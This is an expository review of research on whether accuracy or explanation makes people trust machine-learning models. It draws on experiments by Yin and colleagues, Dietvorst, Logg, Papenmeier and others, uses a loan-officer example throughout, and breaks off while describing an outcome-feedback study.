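# Accuracy, explanation and the grounds of human trust in machines

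## What trust, accuracy and explanation mean

Trust in a machine is a person's willingness to depend on it when they would lose something if it failed. Engineers and psychologists have written about trust in autopilots and factory controllers since the 1970s. Computer scientists have since studied trust in machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases how to predict new ones. People might trust a model because of its accuracy, which is the share of its outputs that are correct, or because of an explanation, which is an account of how it arrives at them.

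*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that trust needs risk, using the example of a loan officer deciding whether to lend with a credit score from a model. A wrong score can lead to a default, the officer wants to avoid one, and the officer knows that the score could be wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, the question of trust does not arise.

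Suppose the developer has told the officer that the model was right on 90 per cent of past loans. This is the model's stated accuracy. It comes from validation, in which the developer tests the model on cases that were not used to build it, to estimate how well it will perform in use. The observed accuracy is the share of scores that the officer sees prove right over the following months. The two can differ because the test data may look very different from the cases the model is used on, as Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In lending, the observed figure is also slow to arrive and incomplete, because a default may take years and the officer cannot see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

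### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of following a system's output. An officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow a score without trusting it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention to rely on the system. The person then acts on that intention unless they lack time or engaging the system takes too much effort. The definition Lee and See found to be most widely used, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), places trust one step later, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In both accounts, trust comes before reliance but does not guarantee it.

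Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting a system when it is right, as when some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation.

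Trustworthiness is the property of a system that makes trust in it well placed, and a system can have it even if nobody trusts it. Jacovi and colleagues tie it to what they call a contract, a particular behaviour the user expects, and count a model as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A credit model might be trustworthy as a predictor of default but not on the equal treatment of two groups of applicants, so whether it is trustworthy depends on the contract. Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an object of trust at all. One argument for this view appeals to empathic modelling, which is predicting another agent by imagining oneself in its place.

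### Calibrated and warranted trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to overreliance, and too little to underreliance. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer who trusts a model that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Their third term, specificity, is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or situation. An officer might have about the right level of trust on average but lack specificity, believing the score as readily for new businesses, on which the model has little data, as for salaried employees. For someone who decides one application at a time, calibrated trust has to be high where the system is right and low where it is wrong, which requires specificity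 as well as the right average level of trust.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness concerns whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right outputs from its wrong ones, rather than its overall performance. Their example is a model that does no better than a coin on yes-or-no questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a credit model is right for 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equal in size. Its accuracy is 50 per cent, but an officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones, and be right 90 per cent of the time.

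Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise. An officer might trust the score because the software looks polished. Polish and accuracy may well go together, since a large budget pays for both, but the officer's trust would not change if someone degraded the model behind the same screens. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good. Other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but calibration in Lee and See's sense only requires trust to match the system's capabilities, which can happen by luck. Distrust can also be warranted, and Jacovi and colleagues consider it desirable when a model cannot fulfil its contract.

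This definition leads to an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The method presumably works only if users get some evidence that the model has changed. Jacovi and colleagues described this area of research as underdeveloped.

On their account, warranted trust has two possible sources. Intrinsic trust rests on the system's reasoning, as when a patient believes a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand how the model actually decides, and that process must agree with what the user already considers sound reasoning. Someone who does not know how a radiologist recognises a tumour gains no intrinsic trust from a model that reads scans, however easy its steps are to follow. Extrinsic trust rests on behaviour, as when a patient believes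 a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A model's history is its validation results or its record in use. Extrinsic trust is therefore trust in the evaluation, which means trusting that the test cases resemble the cases to come, that conditions have not changed since, and that the metric measures what the user cares about.

Lee and See had earlier distinguished an automated system's performance (what it does), its process (how it does it) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Drawing on studies of trust between people, they argue that trust based on only one of these can be fragile, while trust based on several can be quite stable. If that carries over to models, a good record and a sound explanation may support each other as well as compete.

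### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

To judge the reasoning behind a score, the officer needs to see some of it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. It might be a formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, or a short decision tree, which is a series of questions that ends in a verdict. No user can follow how a black-box model gets from input to output. Deep neural networks are the usual example. They pass the input through so many weighted combinations that, according to *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a person could not take in all the information even if someone supplied it.

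A black box can still have a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. LIME, one such method, marks the parts of an input that most influenced a given output. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) describes a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf, an error that LIME traced to the snow in the background. For a credit score, the equivalent would be a note that two missed payments lowered the score most. American lenders already have to provide something similar, because the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit.

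Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that computer scientists often treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses "interpretable" for models constrained in their own form and "explainable" for black boxes that come with a second model to account for them. Broniatowski instead proposes that an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning for the user's purposes. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation is irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

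A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the decision it describes. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) consider both fidelity and model accuracy as possible influences on trust. Other researchers call fidelity "faithfulness" and contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing the explanation sounds.

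Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, produced plausible explanations with no fidelity. They told participants that an AI had used artist, country and lyrics to predict which songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. No such model existed. The researchers set the predictions so that half were right, and had ChatGPT justify each one using a randomly chosen part of the song's lyrics. One justification praised the singer's "emotive delivery", which a system working from lyrics could not have detected. No participant pointed out errors of this kind.

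### How experiments measure trust

The direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Yin and colleagues had people rate their trust in a model from one to ten. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses six statements, such as "I can depend on the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. However, combining answers into a single score may lose information. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Brühlmann and their co-authors had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate it on the most common questionnaire in this field, which dates from 2000. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale running from one to the other. This agrees with Jacovi and colleagues' view that distrust is a separate belief, not just the absence of trust.

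The other method is to watch what people do. Participants in Yin and colleagues' experiments judged speed-dating encounters in sets of 20. For each one they predicted whether a participant would want to see their date again, then saw the model's prediction, and then could revise their own. The researchers computed two measures for each set:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the model ÷ all tasks
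- Switch fraction = initial disagreements that end in agreement ÷ all initial disagreements

Suppose a user first disagrees with the model on 8 of the 20 tasks and switches to the model's answer on 4 of them. The switch fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. The user keeps the 12 answers that already matched, so 16 final answers match and the agreement fraction is 16/20, or 0.8. A user who agreed on 16 tasks from the start and never changed an answer would also have an agreement fraction of 0.8, but a switch fraction of 0. Agreement can therefore mean only that the user and the model reached the same answer separately, a problem that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also raises. The switch fraction avoids this problem but is based on fewer tasks.

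Neither measure accounts for whether the model was right. Suppose the model in the worked example is wrong on 4 tasks, all among the 8 disagreements. A user who switches on those 4 ends with 12 correct answers out of 20, while a user who switches on the other 4 ends with all 20 correct. Both have a switch fraction of 0.5 and an agreement fraction of 0.8, so telling good reliance from bad requires another count.

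The trust people report in questionnaires also may not match their behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow it, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. Yet the correlation was negative within each of the three groups, two with different explanations and one with none, and clearly negative in two of the three. A correlation can reverse like this when groups differ in both their average trust and their average agreement with the system.

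The Eurovision experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. Yet the group with explanations reported more trust (a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). Only 31 of the 80 participants filled in the trust questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in willingness to switch.

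There are several reasons to expect such gaps. Lee and See stress that workload and self-confidence affect reliance independently of trust. Social ease does too. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more because it was easier to approach. An experiment's design can also make people less likely to switch from their first answer. Spillner and colleagues' participants took only about 8 per cent of their opportunities to switch, and the researchers suspect that people who commit to an answer first grow attached to it.

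The questionnaire may also fail to measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if a task is trivial, asking people whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nobody depends on the model's answer. They examined seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, and found only two or three that involved both real effort for the user and real consequences for errors. By this standard, making speed-dating predictions for a flat $1.50 is not a demanding test, though Yin and colleagues paid some participants in their first experiment an extra ten cents for each correct answer.

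Whether accuracy or explanation makes people trust machines is therefore three questions. The first is what raises trust, a psychological question that experiments can test, and a polished screen may be part of the answer. The second is what ought to raise trust, which means asking whether a model's record, its reasoning or both give a person good grounds to depend on it. The third is what leads people to trust the model in the single decisions where it is correct and not in the others, so that the loan officer follows the score for the applicants it gets right and sets it aside for the rest. An officer can trust the model a great deal, and even have good grounds to, and still be unable to tell which applicants it gets right.

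## How a model's accuracy affects trust in it

People follow a model more often when they believe it is more accurate, even if its predictions are the same. Yin and colleagues showed this in three experiments with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants made predictions about real speed dates based on a dater's age, field of study and preferences in a partner, and the scores the dater had given the other person for qualities such as sincerity and ambition.

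### Stated and observed accuracy

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large set of earlier speed daters. These figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases. All four made the same predictions for the forty events in the experiment. After twenty events, participants saw their own score and the model's score, which was 80 per cent for everyone. They then judged the other twenty.

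Before the screen appeared, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Those who had read 60 per cent, 70 per cent or no figure behaved much alike. Yin and colleagues measured the size of the effect with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a measure that differences between groups account for. For the switch fraction, η² was 0.061 before the screen, so stated accuracy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people switched. After the screen, η² fell to 0.014. For trust ratings, it fell from 0.049 to 0.008. Stated accuracy still had an effect after the screen, but people who had read 70 per cent no longer differed detectably from those who had read 90 or 95 per cent. A bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference at any point.

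Stating a model's accuracy may raise trust in it, whatever the figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trying to detect deception trusted a machine's predictions more when given a figure for its accuracy, even one of only 50 per cent. Yin and colleagues' first experiment shows no sign of this effect, since people given no figure behaved like those given one of 60 or 70 per cent.

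The second experiment tested whether the result held when the observed accuracy was not 80 per cent. Its 757 participants read that the model was 60 or 90 per cent accurate, then saw it score either 55 or 100 per cent on the first twenty events. Those who had read 90 per cent still followed the model more than those who had read 60 per cent when it scored 100 per cent, but the stated figure made no detectable difference when it scored 55 per cent.

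Neither of the first two experiments could compare the effects of different observed accuracies, because the models with different scores had judged different events. In the third, all 1,042 people saw the same events. They were told that the model's accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent, and saw it score 55, 80 or 100 per cent in the first half. Its predictions in the second half were the same for everyone. People followed the model more after a high score than after a low one, whichever accuracy they had been told. The stated accuracy also mattered after every score, including 55 per cent. Yin and colleagues suspect that it mattered here but not in the second experiment because 50 and 90 are further apart than 60 and 90.

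Keeping some faith in the stated accuracy is often reasonable, because twenty cases are a small sample. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of scoring 80 per cent or worse on twenty cases, so a score of 80 per cent is only weak evidence against the developer's claim. A score of 55 per cent almost rules the claim out, since the chance of doing that badly is below one in ten thousand. Similarly, a perfect score almost rules out a stated accuracy of 60 per cent, yet people who had read that figure still trusted the model less. Yin and colleagues warn that a few early mistakes in a small sample can turn people against an accurate model unless its designers convey how uncertain the score is.

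### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the feedback screen in all ten groups (five levels of stated accuracy, each with and without the bonus). Even people who had been told the model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored 80 per cent, so they were evidently not just comparing its score with the stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues conjecture that people compare the model's score with their own. That would explain the increase, because only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model.

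The researchers tested this conjecture by looking at people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. Someone who had read that the model was 60 per cent accurate and scored 70 per cent themselves should lose trust if they compare their score with the stated figure, and gain trust if they compare it with the observed 80 per cent. The 146 such people who had read the 60 per cent figure gained trust, with their switch fraction rising by 0.15 in the group without a bonus and by 0.11 in the group with one. Only 30 people who had read a figure of 70 per cent scored between the stated and observed accuracy, too few to establish a rise in switching.

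The analysis was exploratory, so it searched the data for an explanation instead of testing a hypothesis registered in advance. Under that explanation, people who had read that the model was 90 per cent accurate, seen it score 55 per cent and done worse themselves should have gained trust, but they showed no clear change. The experiment also had no group that worked through both halves without the feedback screen, so growing familiarity or fatigue could explain part of the rise.

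If the conjecture is right, a loan officer's trust in a credit model depends partly on the officer's confidence in their own judgement of loans. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how hard the task is. An officer who gets 70 per cent right on old files can then compare that score with the model's 90 per cent.

### Algorithm aversion

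Earlier experiments had found that people trust a model less after seeing how it performs. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used that term for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In their first study, 361 people played university admissions officers and predicted how MBA students would rank among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same application data. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was, a second saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

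People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The result held in two studies where 410 and 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which human error was nearly twice the model's. It also held when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allow this comparison. The choice cost people money, since in the first study the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

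This may have happened because seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it. Their ratings of confidence in the model fell in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues also considered whether people prefer humans because they hope for a perfect forecast, but participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. The researchers concluded that, after seeing mistakes, people learn more quickly that a model is bad than that a person is. Yin and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated factory inspection system, whose failures affected users' trust more than its successes did.

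Part of the loss of confidence was justified, however. People in the control group of the larger airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Participants had not been told the model's accuracy, so seeing its results corrected an expectation that was far too high. Their mistake was to turn to a less accurate forecaster. The effect of seeing the model perform can also be modest. Among people in that study who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

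### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

- Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and changes the guess to 153. The weight on advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

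Logg and colleagues asked participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those people's guesses. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Participants also gave an algorithm's advice more weight when forecasting the chart positions of songs (0.37 compared with 0.21) and when predicting whether one person would find another attractive (0.38 compared with 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

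People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Using the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, Logg and colleagues had people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without showing them how anyone had performed. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent when the alternative was another participant's estimate and by 66 per cent when it was their own.

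Professional experience also affected how people used advice. Seventy national security professionals, most of them working for the US government, made forecasts about politics and business, as did 301 ordinary participants. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary participants'. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may be more like these professionals than like the workers who took part in most of these experiments.

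### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in what people knew about the model, what they saw of its mistakes and what they had to decide.

| Experiments | Information about accuracy beforehand | Feedback on mistakes | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | None | The size of each error, over 10 or 15 forecasts | Bet on the model or a human for all paid forecasts | Seeing the model perform lowered the share who chose it |
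| Logg and colleagues | None | None | How far to move towards advice, or whose estimate to use | Most people favoured the algorithm |
| Yin and colleagues | A percentage, for most groups | One total score after 20 predictions | Follow the model or not, case by case | Trust rose after a score of 80 per cent |

The findings on aversion and appreciation are consistent where their conditions match. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier control groups, who had not seen the model make mistakes, either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after people had seen errors, and Logg and colleagues' participants saw none. Having to choose between an algorithm's judgement and one's own explains some of the remaining difference, as the fall from 88 to 66 per cent suggests. It cannot explain all of the difference, because people also chose a stranger's forecasts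 over the model's.

The rise in trust in Yin and colleagues' first experiment is harder to explain, because participants did learn that the model made mistakes. The form of the feedback may matter. In the admissions task, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw it get one student after another clearly wrong. The speed-dating participants saw only the model's total score, 16 right out of 20, beside their own lower score. They could also overrule the model on any case, while the admissions participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students. Yin and colleagues cite later work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people are more willing to rely on an algorithm if they can slightly adjust its forecasts. None of these papers varies the form of feedback and the type of decision separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

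People do not always lose trust in a system after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred the advice of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, after seeing it make mistakes.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans otherwise. They tested the idea on 163 earlier studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. When either condition was missing, the average preference for humans was half a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 64 per cent of the time.

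Guessing a weight from a photograph fits this account well because it requires skill but no personal attention. Ranking states by airline passengers doesn't require personal attention either, yet people became less willing to use the model after seeing its mistakes. The account can explain this if seeing mistakes makes people think the model is less capable, as the confidence ratings in *Algorithm Aversion* suggest.

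Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a smaller average aversion, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Li's meta-analysis *From Tools to Agents* also reports a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The dispute has therefore moved from whether people are averse to algorithms in general to when they are. These averages are a poor guide to how a particular officer will treat a particular model.

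### Overall accuracy and the case in hand

Suppose that nine out of ten of a lender's borrowers repay. A program that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time, but it misses every default, which is the error the lender most wants to avoid. Its recall for defaults, the share of real cases it catches, is zero. People seem to care which kind of error a system makes. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) about four hypothetical applications, in which people gave more weight to a system's recall than to its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

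A more useful model can still have an overall accuracy that says little about a given applicant. Suppose a credit model handles 1,000 applications. It is right on 97 per cent of the 800 straightforward ones and 62 per cent of the 200 difficult ones:

- Correct predictions = 0.97 × 800 + 0.62 × 200 = 776 + 124 = 900

The developer can truthfully state an accuracy of 90 per cent, but the relevant figure for an applicant with an unusual employment history is 62 per cent. An officer who would be right on 75 per cent of the difficult cases does best to follow the model on the straightforward ones and decide the difficult ones alone. This gives 776 correct decisions on the straightforward cases and 150 on the difficult ones, a total of 926 out of 1,000. The overall figure that Yin and colleagues' participants read gave them no guide to when they should switch from the model's judgement to their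 own.

A good overall score may also lead an officer to trust the model on tasks that nobody has tested.

### Showing the model's confidence in each case

Many models can attach a probability, called the model's confidence, to each prediction. A credit model might give one applicant a 97 per cent chance of repaying and another 62 per cent. These figures are useful if they match the results, so that about 62 per cent of the predictions made with 62 per cent confidence turn out to be right. Statisticians call a model with this property calibrated, but the word has a different meaning in "calibrated trust", which describes the user.

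A model's confidence in a prediction can appear to conflict with its stated accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) studied how people respond to several such indicators together, and gives the example of a model with a stated accuracy of 60 per cent that displays a confidence of 0.9. Both figures can be right if the case is unusually easy. But if the model displays 0.9 on nearly every case and is right on only 60 per cent of them, its confidence is inflated. A loan officer could check for this by comparing the model's average confidence over many loans with the share of its predictions that proved correct, which should be about equal.

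Experiments offer fairly encouraging evidence that displaying a model's confidence helps. Papantonis and Belle (2023) report in *Why not both?* that Zhang and colleagues (2020) found confidence improved trust more than explanations did. Papantonis and Belle also describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people and the model were about equally accurate on their own. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence made more accurate decisions than either the people or the model alone, and adding explanations did not improve accuracy further.

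Papantonis and Belle then ran an experiment in which 112 people predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year from eight facts, including age, occupation and education. The model was right on 75 per cent of the cases, and people in a small pilot were right on about 66 per cent. The researchers chose 56 cases, split equally among the four combinations of high or low model confidence and high or low human confidence. Showing people the model's confidence was enough to improve their performance, while explanations improved their understanding of the model.

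The choice of cases probably made the confidence figures easier to use than they would be at work. Papantonis and Belle counted confidence of up to 65 per cent as low and from 80 per cent as high, and left out the ambiguous cases in between. A loan officer would have to decide those cases too, and 72 per cent confidence gives less guidance about whether to follow the model or overrule it.

Displayed confidence also improves decisions only if the person knows something that the model does not. In the example of 1,000 applications, an officer who is right on 60 per cent of the difficult cases gains nothing from knowing which cases are difficult, because the model is right on 62 per cent of them. If the officer decided those cases alone, the total would fall from 900 correct decisions to 896. To use the model's confidence well, officers need a fair idea of their own accuracy on the same kind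 of case. Papantonis and Belle found that people's confidence in their own answers significantly influenced how accurate they and the model were together. They also cite earlier experiments in which people were biased towards trusting their own abilities over an automated system's. An officer with that bias might overrule the model even when its 97 per cent confidence in a decision is justified.

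## Accuracy and explanation compared directly

An experiment has to vary both accuracy and explanation to compare their effects on trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) did this with three programs that labelled tweets as offensive or not. Participants imagined running the social media pages of a company aiming at 15- to 20-year-olds. Each person first labelled 15 tweets alone. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were actually the same ones, with a program's answer beside each.

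The best program, a neural network, was right on 97 per cent of test tweets. The second was a simpler model that added up a weight for each word. The researchers made it cruder by setting every weight to 1 or −1, and it was then right on 76 per cent. The third was the same network as the first, but trained on reversed labels, so it was right on only 3 per cent. Some participants saw only the program's answer. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the program or words picked at random. Of the 327 responses, 286 were valid, which left about 32 people in each of the nine groups.

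To check the fidelity of the highlights, the researchers gave each program only the four highlighted words and compared its answer with its answer for the whole tweet. The two answers agreed at least 97 per cent of the time for the influential words and about three-quarters of the time for the random ones. Since half the tweets were offensive, guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so the random highlights were poor explanations but still carried some information about the program's answer.

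The table gives the average answer to a 19-item trust questionnaire and how often people replaced a correct label with the program's wrong one when they had the chance.

| Program's accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Followed into error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 0.13 |
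| 76% | None | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 0.09 |

### Accuracy and self-reported trust

Self-reported trust rose with accuracy. Every version of the most accurate program scored higher than every version of the middle one, which scored higher than every version of the least accurate. No explanation raised trust. Both kinds of highlight lowered it for the most accurate program, and random highlights lowered it for the middle one. Explanations made little difference to trust in the least accurate program, so faithful explanations did not lead people to trust a bad classifier.

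Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation, but how much more depends on the range of accuracy compared. Without highlights, trust was 0.4 points lower for the 76 per cent program than for the 97 per cent one. Adding random highlights to the 76 per cent program lowered trust by another 0.4 points, so a bad explanation reduced trust as much as a drop of 21 percentage points in accuracy. Accuracy appears to matter far more only when the comparison includes a program that is nearly always wrong, and nobody would deploy such a program.

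Participants could also judge the programs' accuracy for themselves. At least three people had labelled each tweet in the source collection, and the researchers kept only tweets on which all the labellers agreed. Most readers would therefore know the right answer, and participants had already given their own. A loan officer cannot check a credit score this way, so accuracy may influence trust less in lending than it did here.

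People may have been responding to how often the program agreed with them. They rated the worst program as much less predictable than the best (2.1 compared with 3.2, without highlights), although it always gave the opposite answer. Anyone who noticed this could have predicted it just as well and reversed its labels.

The researchers suggest that highlights lowered trust because people expect a program to reason as they do. The network picks out words that are statistically associated with offensive tweets, which may not be the words a person would choose. Seeing them can disappoint people, even if they are exactly the words the program used. Participants did not feel that the highlights helped, rating their understanding of the best program at 3.9 out of 5 with faithful highlights and 4.1 with none. For the middle program, which made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, faithful highlights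 did not lower trust. The researchers think that people who notice more mistakes may welcome some indication of why they happen.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues also found that accuracy had the more general effect, in a task where the right answer is much less obvious. Their participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of high or low accuracy, with or without human-like explanations. Trust was significantly higher for the accurate model, and reported trust in it grew over the cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect, but they increased trust in the high-accuracy model, whereas Papenmeier and colleagues had found that explanations reduced trust in theirs. If highlighted words lower trust by looking unlike human reasoning, explanations that resemble it could well raise trust.

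### Following a model into error

In the tweet experiment, people's behavior didn't match the trust they reported. Those who saw faithful highlights from the best program reported trusting it less than those who saw none, but they agreed with its wrong answers six times as often (0.36 compared with 0.06). This may be because the highlights made wrong answers look right. If the program mislabels a harmless tweet because of one crude word, highlighting that word draws attention to the strongest evidence for the wrong label.

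This result is based on very few decisions. A program that is right 97 per cent of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had about one chance to copy a mistake. With about 32 people in a group, the difference between rates of 0.36 and 0.06 is about ten people. The middle program gave each person three or four chances, and the rates were almost the same whether the highlights were faithful, random or absent. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable, and ask for further research to validate the measure.

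In a more recent experiment, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 German speakers to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology had rated the applicants beforehand, and the researchers treated their ratings as correct. Three of the algorithm's estimates matched these ratings, and the other three were 40 per cent too low.

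Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each of five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the estimate. When an estimate was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage and their English as a weaker one, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers intended such contradictions to help people notice that the estimate was wrong.

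The charts had the opposite effect. People who saw a chart stayed closer to the inaccurate estimates than people who didn't, but the charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate ones. People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 for those without. This is firmer evidence than the tweet experiment that an explanation can lead people to rely more on an error, because each person saw three wrong estimates instead of one wrong label.

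The study by Hunsicker and colleagues still has limits. Its comparison of behaviour with and without charts was exploratory, and every error was in the same direction. Its data also date from August and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people who have since used chatbots every day may respond differently.

Accuracy again raised self-reported trust, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. After each applicant, the researchers asked participants whether the algorithm had returned the value they expected. Once the researchers controlled for the answers, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust. Participants apparently read the CV, formed their own view and trusted the algorithm when its value was close to theirs. This is reasonable if their own judgment is good, but users may lose trust in an algorithm that is right about an applicant they have misjudged.

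### Explanations compared with outcome feedback

A designer can also show users how each prediction turned out, which researchers call outcome feedback. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. The experiments, like those of Yin and colleagues, used records of real speed dates. Participants estimated the probability that a couple would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own.

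Some participants saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw a bar chart, either of the factors that mattered most to the model overall (a global explanation) or of those that mattered most for that couple (a local explanation). Half of each of these three groups also learned the actual outcome after each couple. The experiment measured trust by the weight on advice, as in Logg and colleagues' experiments.

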